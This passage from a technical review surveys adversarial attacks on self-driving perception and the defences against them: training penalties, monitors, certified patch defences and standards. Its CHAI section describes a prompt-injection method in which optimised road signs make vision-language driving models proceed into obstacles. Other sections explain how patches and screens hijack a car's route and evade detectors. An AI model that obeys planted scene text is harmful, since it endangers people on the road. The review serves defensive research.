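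Interfuser usually lost less of its score than Transfuser. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to Interfuser's safety controller, which limits the commands using the network's predictions of where objects are. As with the GPS rule, software outside the main driving prediction provided part of the protection but made ordinary driving worse.

They also built a detector, AD², that uses only the camera images. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer, a type of network that relates the parts of its input to each other, then checks for disagreement between three cameras with overlapping views. A second transformer checks for disagreement between each set of images and the previous one. The detector labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

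AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, compared with 98.1% for an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters. But the test used the same three types of attack as the training data, so AD² may have learned what those attacks look like rather than what consistent images look like. A method trained only on normal images partly separated blur from them but did not separate the other two attacks.

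The perfect score does not rule out frequent false alarms. The test contained 1,780 normal samples, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds. The researchers suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that stops it safely, but they did not test this. A printed patch might also get past such a detector, because it is a real object that overlapping cameras all see and that stays in place from frame to frame.

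### Steering a car to another destination

A patch on the road works only while the car approaches it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead put the pattern on a screen at the back of another car, which drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim car. Their system, JackZebra, aims to lead the victim car to a destination the attacker chooses, without a crash.

Before the attack, software computes a set of patterns for five steering angles, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. It makes each pattern more robust by alternately searching for surroundings in which the pattern fails and improving the pattern for those surroundings. During the drive, a rear-facing camera measures where the victim is, and JackZebra calculates the correction it wants:

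correction = −k₁·l − k₂·θ

Here l is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's route, θ is the difference between the victim's heading and the route's direction, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed weights. JackZebra then displays the pattern for the closest steering angle. At red lights and stop signs, it switches the pattern off so the victim stops normally.

The researchers took 13 simulated routes and chose three false destinations for each, reached through one, two or three intersections. They tested TCP and SimLingo, a model that combines vision, language and driving. JackZebra hijacked each model in 34 of 39 cases. Its success rate fell with distance, to 10 of 13 on the longest routes for both models. A filter that smooths out conspicuous patterns reduced successful hijackings of TCP on one-intersection routes from 13 of 14 to nine. In four of the five failures, the victim had covered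 at least 98% of the false route.

Measures that score each frame separately would miss much of this attack. Going straight through a green light is correct in any single frame and wrong only because the passenger wanted to turn left. In a comparison of traffic offences, none of the hijacked cars ran a red light, though two rolled through stop signs.

Per-frame figures can also make the attack look weaker than it is. After a change of pattern, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction only 73.3% of the time. But the attacker can correct a poor response with the next pattern, so the attack does not require ten correct responses in a row, which would have a probability of only 0.733¹⁰, or about 4%. If the victim is 40 centimetres off the false route and each correction removes half the deviation, about 1 centimetre remains after five corrections.

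The attack's success against TCP is hard to reconcile with the GPS rule that defeated Wong and colleagues' patches. A pattern that stays in view can't fully explain it, because the rule also overrode a constant false left turn. Sun and colleagues do not discuss the rule. Their version of TCP may have lacked it, or the changes in direction may have stayed within its limits. A comparison with a lead car showing a blank screen would separate the effect of the patterns from any tendency to follow the car ahead.

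In a physical test, a small model car followed another that carried a phone as its screen. The patterns turned the following car's steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and 13.1 degrees to the right. Without them, it drove almost straight. The test showed that the patterns can control the direction of a turn, but not that they can divert a whole journey. Sun and colleagues suggest checking a drive for consistency over a longer period, using maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. A car with a planned route could detect the first wrong turn this way. The CARLA leaderboard already fails any agent that strays more than 30 metres from its route.

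### Signs that give orders

Some driving models are vision-language models, which can read text in a scene. They convert an image and a written prompt into the same kind of internal data, and a language model combines them into an answer. DriveLM, for example, takes images from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene and then chooses an action such as braking or turning left. Reading helps with temporary signs at roadworks, but a model can also follow words in the scene as if they were instructions.

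In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this with signs that people can read too. The attacker needs only to query the model, not to know its weights. A second language model proposes short commands and uses feedback on which ones worked to build a list of promising phrases. An optimisation program then tries random combinations of phrase, lettering colour and background colour, keeps those that succeed on the most images, and draws its next attempts from similar combinations.

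With GPT-4o as DriveLM's language model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of tests. On images that the optimisation hadn't used, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. The result is less clear for InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, which gave the attacker's chosen action 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one, with both figures varying by about 15 points.

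A sign's colours could affect whether it worked. In one example, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. The next table shows the separate effects of wording and colour on DriveLM when the attacker wanted the car to proceed.

| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the list, optimised colours | 58.3% | 43.1% |
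| Phrases from the list, plain colours | 66.2% | 50.6% |
| Both optimised | 84.2% | 55.2% |

Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than colour. For DriveLM the difference is modest, partly because even the random phrases came from a list of promising ones. Their drone tests give stronger evidence. When a drone used GPT-4o to look for a police car, poorly chosen words never worked, however good the colours, while well-chosen words in plain colours worked 86.5% of the time.

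The DriveLM signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English ("Turn izquierda"), so bystanders might not understand a sign that the model follows. These are individual examples without success rates. The optimisation didn't vary where the signs were placed for DriveLM, but the researchers compared two positions in photographs from a small robot car with another robot in its way. GPT-4o answered "proceed" in 87.8% of cases when the printed sign was on the other robot and in 92.5% when it stood to the side. InternVL2.5 did so in 54.3% and 42.1% of cases respectively. Given the variation between tests, neither position was clearly more effective.

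GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it often interpreted the scene correctly. In one case it recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then treated the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that moving was safe. The model read the sign correctly but gave it too much weight, which isn't quite brittleness. The effect of colour is closer to brittleness, since a different shade doesn't change what the words mean.

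Resistance to one of these attacks doesn't imply resistance to the other. In a drone-landing test with another vision-language model, Burbano and colleagues tried a conventional adversarial patch, which succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes a model harder to fool with such patterns. But JackZebra's patterns steered SimLingo well, although it also contains a language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also calls the robustness of such driving systems to printed patches a major concern.

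Ignoring all text would stop these signs from working, but the car would then also ignore a road worker's sign. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction isn't practical on a public street, where anyone may need to warn a car. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. The model should reject a command to drive towards pedestrians, whatever the sign looks like.

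### How far the tested models are from cars on the road

Wong and colleagues know of no real vehicle that uses the agents they attacked. Those agents date from 2021 and 2022, and the tests took place in one simulated town. The DriveLM tests used general-purpose models not specially trained for driving and scored their answers to still images, with the sign added digitally. Burbano and colleagues expect that training a model for driving wouldn't by itself remove the weakness, but left this for later work.

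Sun and colleagues point to driverless services already on public roads, such as those of Waymo and Baidu, but did not test those services' vehicles. They tested whether patterns computed for one version of TCP work on others. On four routes, one of the other versions followed the false route to the end every time, and another covered 79% to 100% of it. All the versions share the same basic design, so these results are weak evidence about whether the patterns would work on a manufacturer's secret network. Wang and colleagues tried sign attacks developed on public networks against cars on sale, and most of the attacks failed.

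That test recorded only what the dashboard displayed, which isn't enough to judge an end-to-end model. Researchers would have to record the planned path and the car's movements on a closed track, with and without the attack. They would also have to find out which rules and backup systems can overrule the network.

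## What training, runtime monitoring and certification achieve

Ordinary training scores each image separately, so a network that finds a pedestrian in one frame and misses her in the next has the same training error as one that makes equally many mistakes in a steadier pattern. Engineers can penalize this flicker during training, check the network's output while the car is driving, or try to prove that certain attacks can't succeed.

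### Penalties for disagreement between frames

Varghese, Gujamagadi and colleagues, in *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss*, designed such a penalty for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Objects move between frames, so comparing the same pixel in both would penalise correct answers. The researchers therefore estimated how far each pixel had moved, shifted the earlier prediction by that amount, and measured how well it overlapped the new one:

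consistency loss = 1 − average IoU of the shifted earlier prediction and the new one

total loss = (1 − α) · ordinary loss + α · consistency loss

The weight α sets how much steadiness counts. The consistency loss needs no labels, so engineers can use any driving video. On recorded street scenes, it had these effects:

| Network | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
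| HRNetV2 | 64.1% → 68.3% | 74.1% → 72.7% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 65.1% → 67.9% | 69.1% → 62.2% |

DeepLabv3+ lost almost seven points of accuracy and gained fewer than three of consistency, although the paper's abstract describes the decrease in accuracy as slight. On computer-generated video, both networks improved slightly on both measures.

A network can also satisfy a consistency penalty by being wrong in both frames. In *Frame-To-Frame Consistent Semantic Segmentation*, Rebol and Knöbelreiter (2020) tried to prevent this by applying the penalty only to pixels that the network classified correctly in at least one of the two frames. With a heavy penalty, the share of consistent pixels rose from 98.0% to 98.6%, but accuracy fell from 49.0% to 46.3%. The share of consistently wrong pixels still rose, from 3.4% to 3.7%.

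Giving the network a memory of earlier frames helped much more. The best version combined this memory with a moderate penalty. Compared with a network that processed single frames, it reduced inconsistent pixels from 4.5% to 1.3% and raised accuracy from 45.2% to 57.9%.

*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* applies a similar penalty to three-dimensional boxes and calls the method Prediction Consistency Learning. Software takes two lidar scans, randomly flips, rotates and scales each one, and pairs the detections that belong to the same real object. It then reverses the random changes and calculates the error of each detection. The penalty for a pair is

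(change in confidence error)² + |change in location error| + |change in size error| + |change in heading error|

Comparing errors instead of positions avoids penalising the object's real movement. This comparison adds no penalty for a box that is half a metre too far left in both scans, but the ordinary training loss still penalises that error.

The paper briefly fine-tuned the CenterPoint detector with this penalty. The table shows accuracy and the Stability Index (SI), which is higher when the detector's boxes and scores change less between frames.

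| Further training | Vehicles, accuracy | Vehicles, SI | Pedestrians, accuracy | Pedestrians, SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.73 | 80.52 | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Without the penalty | 73.70 | 80.93 | 69.55 | 68.35 |
| Penalty, same scan used twice | 75.57 | 85.42 | 70.18 | 71.87 |
| Penalty, scans up to 16 frames apart | 74.54 | 86.00 | 67.82 | 73.14 |

Most of the gain came from using the same scan twice with different random changes. Much of this detector's instability therefore seems to come from sensitivity to how a scene is presented, such as its rotation or scale, rather than from real changes over time. Using scans from different moments made the boxes slightly steadier still, but lowered accuracy for pedestrians below the original detector's. For cyclists, the penalty hardly changed the index.

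The method adds no computing time in the car. Merging four scans into one input adds time, but with it another detector, PV R-CNN, scored an index of 87.50 for vehicles. That is higher than any version of CenterPoint in the table. These experiments used ordinary recordings, so they don't show whether a steadier detector is harder to attack.

### Adversarial training and its limits

Adversarial training changes the goal of training to

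minimise over the weights: the average over images of max J(x + δ, y)

The maximum is over every change δ that the attacker is allowed to make. At each training step, software searches for a harmful change to the image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. If the search takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The trained network runs as fast as it would after ordinary training.

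How much training on attacks helps depends on how closely the real attack resembles those used in training. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with patches and tested it on patches for several kinds of object. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, misclassified it or misplaced its box. SysAdv is the patch that Wang and colleagues redesigned in 2023 to make a simulated car run a stop sign.

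| Patch | Success against the ordinary detector | Success after training on stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| SysAdv on a stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Rectangular patch on a person | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Square patch on a person | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Wide patch at a traffic light | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Patch in a fixed place on a car | 91.3% | 61.4% |

The training protected stop signs well but people hardly at all. It also lowered the detector's average precision on unaltered images from 37.1% to 34.6%. A manufacturer could train on patches for every important type of object, but would still have to guess what future patches will look like.

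### Votes over several frames

Software can also steady the output after the network has run. Suppose that it reports an object only if the detector found it in at least four of the last seven frames. If the detector misses a car in 16% of frames, and the frames are independent, the share of frames in which the vote fails is

Σ C(7, k) · 0.16ᵏ · 0.84⁷⁻ᵏ for k = 4 to 7, which is about 1.5%

C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of seven. The vote delays reporting a new object, because the software has to wait for four detections. At 20 frames a second, the fourth detection comes at least 0.15 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 mph travels 2 metres in that time.

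The vote helps much less if misses occur in consecutive frames. If the detector still misses the car in 16% of frames but each run of misses lasts ten frames on average, the vote fails about 15% of the time. A vote over 21 frames would bridge more of these runs, but it would delay the detection of a new object by at least half a second, or almost 7 metres of travel.

The majority vote makes a persistent attack more effective. Once the detector misses an object in more than half of all frames, the software discards the correct detections as if they were errors. If misses are independent across frames, the vote raises a miss rate of 60% to 71%, and one of 90% to 99.7%.

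In an outdoor test by Wu and colleagues, the SysAdv patch succeeded in 78% of frames when the camera was between 12 and 8 metres from the sign, and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. If those were all missed detections, a seven-frame vote would have missed the sign about 95% of the time at the longer range and every time at the shorter range. An appearing attack that lasts half a second also passes the vote, because it affects most of the frames counted.

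### Monitors that look for impossible changes

A monitor checks whether the detections break a rule and raises an alarm if they do. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, wrote such rules in a formal language that can describe how objects change over time. Two of their rules are:

- If an object scores above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image, it must also appear in the previous frame with a score above 0.7.
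- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area.

They ran the monitor in the CARLA simulator with a YOLO detector and a tracker. With ten objects in view, checking either rule took less than a millisecond per frame. They measured only speed, not how often the rules raised false alarms or missed real errors.

Both rules would miss some failures and raise some false alarms. The first compares an object with its past, so it raises an alarm when a lost object comes back with a high score, but not while the object is missing. It would therefore miss a patch that hides a stop sign permanently, and it could raise a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because the pedestrian was not visible in the previous frame.

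The second rule would accept the box shift in the earlier tracker-hijacking example, where the false box still covered half of the real one. But it could raise a false alarm whenever the car turns a corner. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns one degree between frames, a distant pedestrian moves about 17 pixels across the image. A box 20 pixels wide would then overlap the previous one by only about 13%. Correcting for the camera's rotation would prevent this.

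A stricter check tests whether an object's motion is possible for its class. A car can't slide sideways, and tyre grip limits its acceleration to roughly 10 metres per second squared. In the hijacking example, the false box gave a stationary car a sideways speed of 10 pixels per frame. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and 100 pixels wide in the image, that is 5.4 metres per second, reached within a thirtieth of a second. This implies an acceleration of about 160 metres per second squared, so the check would detect the attack at once.

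Ordinary jitter can also imply impossible accelerations. With the same tracker settings, a box 5 pixels out of place implies an acceleration of 16 metres per second squared. Averaging over more frames would remove most of these false alarms, but a hijacking attack needs only about three frames. The check also can't detect an error that looks like normal driving. In the Munich test drives, the parked vehicle seemed to merge at 5 metres per second, which is an ordinary speed for a car.

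### False alarms and attackers who know the defence

*Weighted Average Precision*, by Chai, Lu and Velipasalar, evaluates a program that detects attacks by comparing the detections on each image with those on a simplified copy. The program was right about 72% to 73% of the time when it judged single frames. Requiring a large difference in three consecutive frames raised its accuracy to between 91.2% and 97.6%, depending on the attack. The paper reports 2.86% false alarms and 3.16% missed attacks.

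That is still a lot of false alarms for a car. If the program judged ten separate groups of three frames every second, it would raise a false alarm about every 3.5 seconds. Braking each time would be dangerous, so the response has to be mild. Chai, Lu and Velipasalar suggest falling back on the tracker's predictions or asking the driver to take over. They tested the program only against standard attacks that were not designed to evade it. The tests of the AD² detector for end-to-end models have the same limit.

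An attacker's ignorance of the defence matters because many defences work only until an attacker designs a pattern for them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple attacks designed with full knowledge of the system easily broke most defences that clean up the image before the network processes it. In the more recent comparison by Wu and colleagues, one defence smooths areas where brightness changes abruptly, as it does in many patches. It reduced the success rate of the normal SysAdv patch from 72.8% to 52.1%, but a smooth-textured version of the patch succeeded in 37.5% of images without the defence and 41.4% with it.

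Wu and colleagues propose AdROD, a defence meant to deny attackers a fixed target. A second network turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights, producing up to ten new detectors for every frame. The same random numbers determine how pixels are shuffled within 4-by-4 blocks of the image each new detector receives. A patch that fools one detector often fails on others, so strong disagreement between detectors is typical of an object under attack. The software therefore keeps a weak detection if the detectors disagree strongly about it.

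Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one. On a small computer for robots and vehicles, the processing rate fell from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore built a second version that normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the software starts the extra detectors one by one until it finds the object again. This version processed an average of 13.9 frames a second under attack and ran at almost full speed otherwise.

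| Test of SysAdv on a stop sign | No defence | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, outdoor test at up to 20 metres | not reported | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Success, car at 20 km/h, high-resolution patch | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Success, car at 20 km/h, low-resolution patch | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

In a simulator, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand version occasionally missed one because the car captured too few frames of the sign to establish a track before the patch took effect.

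Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the defence except the random numbers. Against the always-on version, this attacker's best patch succeeded in 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed without that knowledge. Trying to make the detectors agree did not help the attacker.

They did not run this test on the on-demand version, whose trigger adds a weakness because it needs an existing track. In the outdoor test, the tracker had time to create one because the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres. A patch that hides the sign from the start would never activate the extra detectors. The trigger also ignores objects that shrink before they disappear, so an attacker might look for a patch that makes the sign's bounding box shrink gradually.

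### How masking and voting give a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that holds for every attack of a defined kind, even if the attacker knows the defence. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees that the system gives the same answer whatever a patch shows, from certified detection, which guarantees that the system raises an alarm whenever a patch changes the answer.

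One method of recovery, which *PatchCensor* (2021) describes, lets many small regions of the image vote. Suppose that an image is 224 pixels wide, and that a network classifies 224 vertical bands of it separately, one starting at each column. If the bands are b pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches at most m + b − 1 bands. At worst, the attacker moves all those votes from the leading class to the runner-up. The answer is therefore safe if

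votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up > 2(m + b − 1)

With 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel square patch, which covers about 2% of the image, the leading class must be ahead by more than 100 votes to guarantee that the patch can't change the result. A vote of 170 for "stop sign" and 40 for "speed limit" meets this condition. A vote of 140 to 60 does not, though the answer may still be correct. The method fails if the patch covers the part of the image that the decision depends on.

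Other methods cover parts of the image with masks. If the masks cover every place where a patch could be, at least one masked image contains no pixel that the attacker controls. *CertMask* (2025) reports a guaranteed accuracy of 75.5% on a large collection of photographs with a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for an earlier masking method. But it only classifies whole images, and a driving system also has to find the objects in them.

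Detectors have proved harder to certify. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, first with one side of the image covered and then with the other. It removes boxes that duplicate those from the full image and merges the rest into the output.

Suppose a truck spans columns 200 to 440 of an image 640 pixels wide, and a patch covering 1% of the image spans columns 290 to 354. Splitting the image at column 280 leaves a left part without the patch, but that part shows only a third of the truck. If the detector recognises the truck from that third, no pattern on the patch can prevent the detection. If the patch is elsewhere in the scene, a suitable split leaves the whole truck visible in the part without the patch, so guarantees are much easier to obtain.

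The guarantee rests on several assumptions. There is one patch, and it doesn't cover the whole object. The engineers must also specify its size, shape and possible positions when they calculate the guarantee, though the defence itself doesn't need this information. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and

area shared with the true box / area of the true box > T

for a chosen limit T. This doesn't penalise a box for being too large. A box covering the entire image would score a perfect 1, so the guarantee shows that the system notices a pedestrian somewhere but not that it locates her well enough to drive around her. It also says nothing about appearing attacks.

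According to Xiang and colleagues, an earlier defence, *DetectorGuard* (2021), gave a guarantee for only about 30% of objects in one public photo collection and 10% in another, even when the patch covered just 1% of the image and was far from the object. ObjectSeeker protected two to six times as many objects, an increase of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, while accuracy without an attack fell by about one point. Comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 still used ObjectSeeker to represent certified detectors.

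Those comparisons also show the drawbacks of the guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long to run as the ordinary detector, which would mean less than one image a second on their computer. It reduced the success rate of the SysAdv patch only from 72.8% to 65.1%, and a patch on cars succeeded as often as before. These patches covered much of the object, so few halves of the image can have shown enough of it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ObjectSeeker, because Wu and colleagues also counted poorly placed boxes as successful attacks, while ObjectSeeker guarantees only that a box will cover part of the object.

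*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that two defences without guarantees kept average precision above 80% under attack, compared with about 70% for ObjectSeeker, a certified defence. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises exponentially with the number of patches. However, nobody has proved how well the other two defences would perform against attacks that were not tested.

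A guarantee is also hard to use on the road. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that engineers calculate it on test images whose correct answers they know. A moving car doesn't have those answers, so it can't tell whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian ahead. According to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), earlier methods of certified detection can't cover images that the network misclassifies even without a patch. The paper's own method extends the guarantee to some of these. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

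For semantic segmentation, *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives a separate guarantee for every pixel. It also counts false alerts (correctly classified pixels that trigger an alarm when there is no patch), which matter as much in a car as the guarantee does.

### Protection against hardware errors

A robust network can still give a wrong answer if the chip miscalculates. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, each recording whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A flipped bit makes a unique combination of checks fail, which identifies the bit. For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough to locate any single error, and an eighth lets the memory detect two errors but not correct them. This protection takes 12.5% more memory. Three or more errors in one 64-bit block can escape it, and it doesn't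 detect mistakes in the chip's arithmetic.

Two processors can detect calculation errors by running the same calculation and comparing the results. A difference shows that an error occurred, but not which processor made it. With three processors, the system can use the result that at least two agree on, but this requires three times as many processors as running the calculation once.

Neural networks allow a cheaper check because they consist largely of multiplications of the form y = W·x, where x is a list of inputs and W a table of weights. Engineers add up all the rows of W in advance and store the result as an extra row s. While the network runs, the chip checks whether

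s·x = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

For 1,000 outputs, this adds about 0.1% to the number of multiplications. A weight that flips after the engineers have calculated s also causes a mismatch. The chip has to allow for rounding, so very small errors pass the check, but these rarely change a detection.

Limiting activation values can also reduce the damage from a flipped bit. Activations are the numbers one layer passes to the next, and engineers can record the normal range for each layer. In the earlier example, a flipped bit turned the weight 0.125 into 8,192. With an input of 0.5, that weight contributes 4,096 to the next value instead of about 0.06. If values in this layer never normally exceed 10, the chip can replace anything larger with 10. The result is still wrong, but it no longer overwhelms every other value. If weights are stored as 8-bit integers, a flipped bit may change 0.125 to −0.88, and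 the resulting activation could easily stay within the normal range, where the limit has no effect.

These measures don't help against adversarial inputs, because the error comes from what the network has learned. Even a processor without faults computes the wrong answer, and a second processor running the same network computes it too.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for triggering conditions, reduce the hazards these conditions cause and test the result. Abrecht and colleagues explain that clause 11 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use to check the estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the world changes. The standard sets no limit for flicker or for the success rates of adversarial patches.

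ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Manufacturers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component and its training data, test the component, monitor it in use, and use evidence to argue that it is safe enough. The specification covers inadequate outputs as well as design errors and random hardware errors.

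Under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 cybersecurity standard, manufacturers identify what an attacker could damage and how, then rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. They decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk, and keep looking for new vulnerabilities after the vehicle is on sale. The standard doesn't prescribe particular defences.

The three ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. It has been in force since January 2021, and the European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system to sell a type of vehicle, and must show that it has assessed and treated the risks to that type. It must also monitor attacks and report to the authorities at least once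 a year.

Under these rules, two processes assess the brittleness of the same network. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, although Abrecht and colleagues use an adversarial patch as an example of a triggering condition. Safety engineers estimate how often snow makes the network miss a stop sign and how serious that is, while security engineers estimate how hard it is to cause the same failure with a sticker and how much harm it would cause.

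Safety engineers and security engineers can both underrate the same weakness. Suppose a pattern hides a stop sign from a vehicle's perception system and occurs by chance on one sign in a million. Safety engineers may give it a low priority because it is rare. Security engineers may do the same because making the pattern takes skill and affects only one junction at a time. Neither rating accounts for other, more common patterns that might trigger the same weakness.

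Remedies also affect both safety and security engineering. If security engineers add adversarial training, the network may become less accurate on ordinary scenes, so safety engineers have to repeat their tests. If safety engineers lower a score threshold to detect more pedestrians, an attacker can more easily make the network detect one that isn't there.
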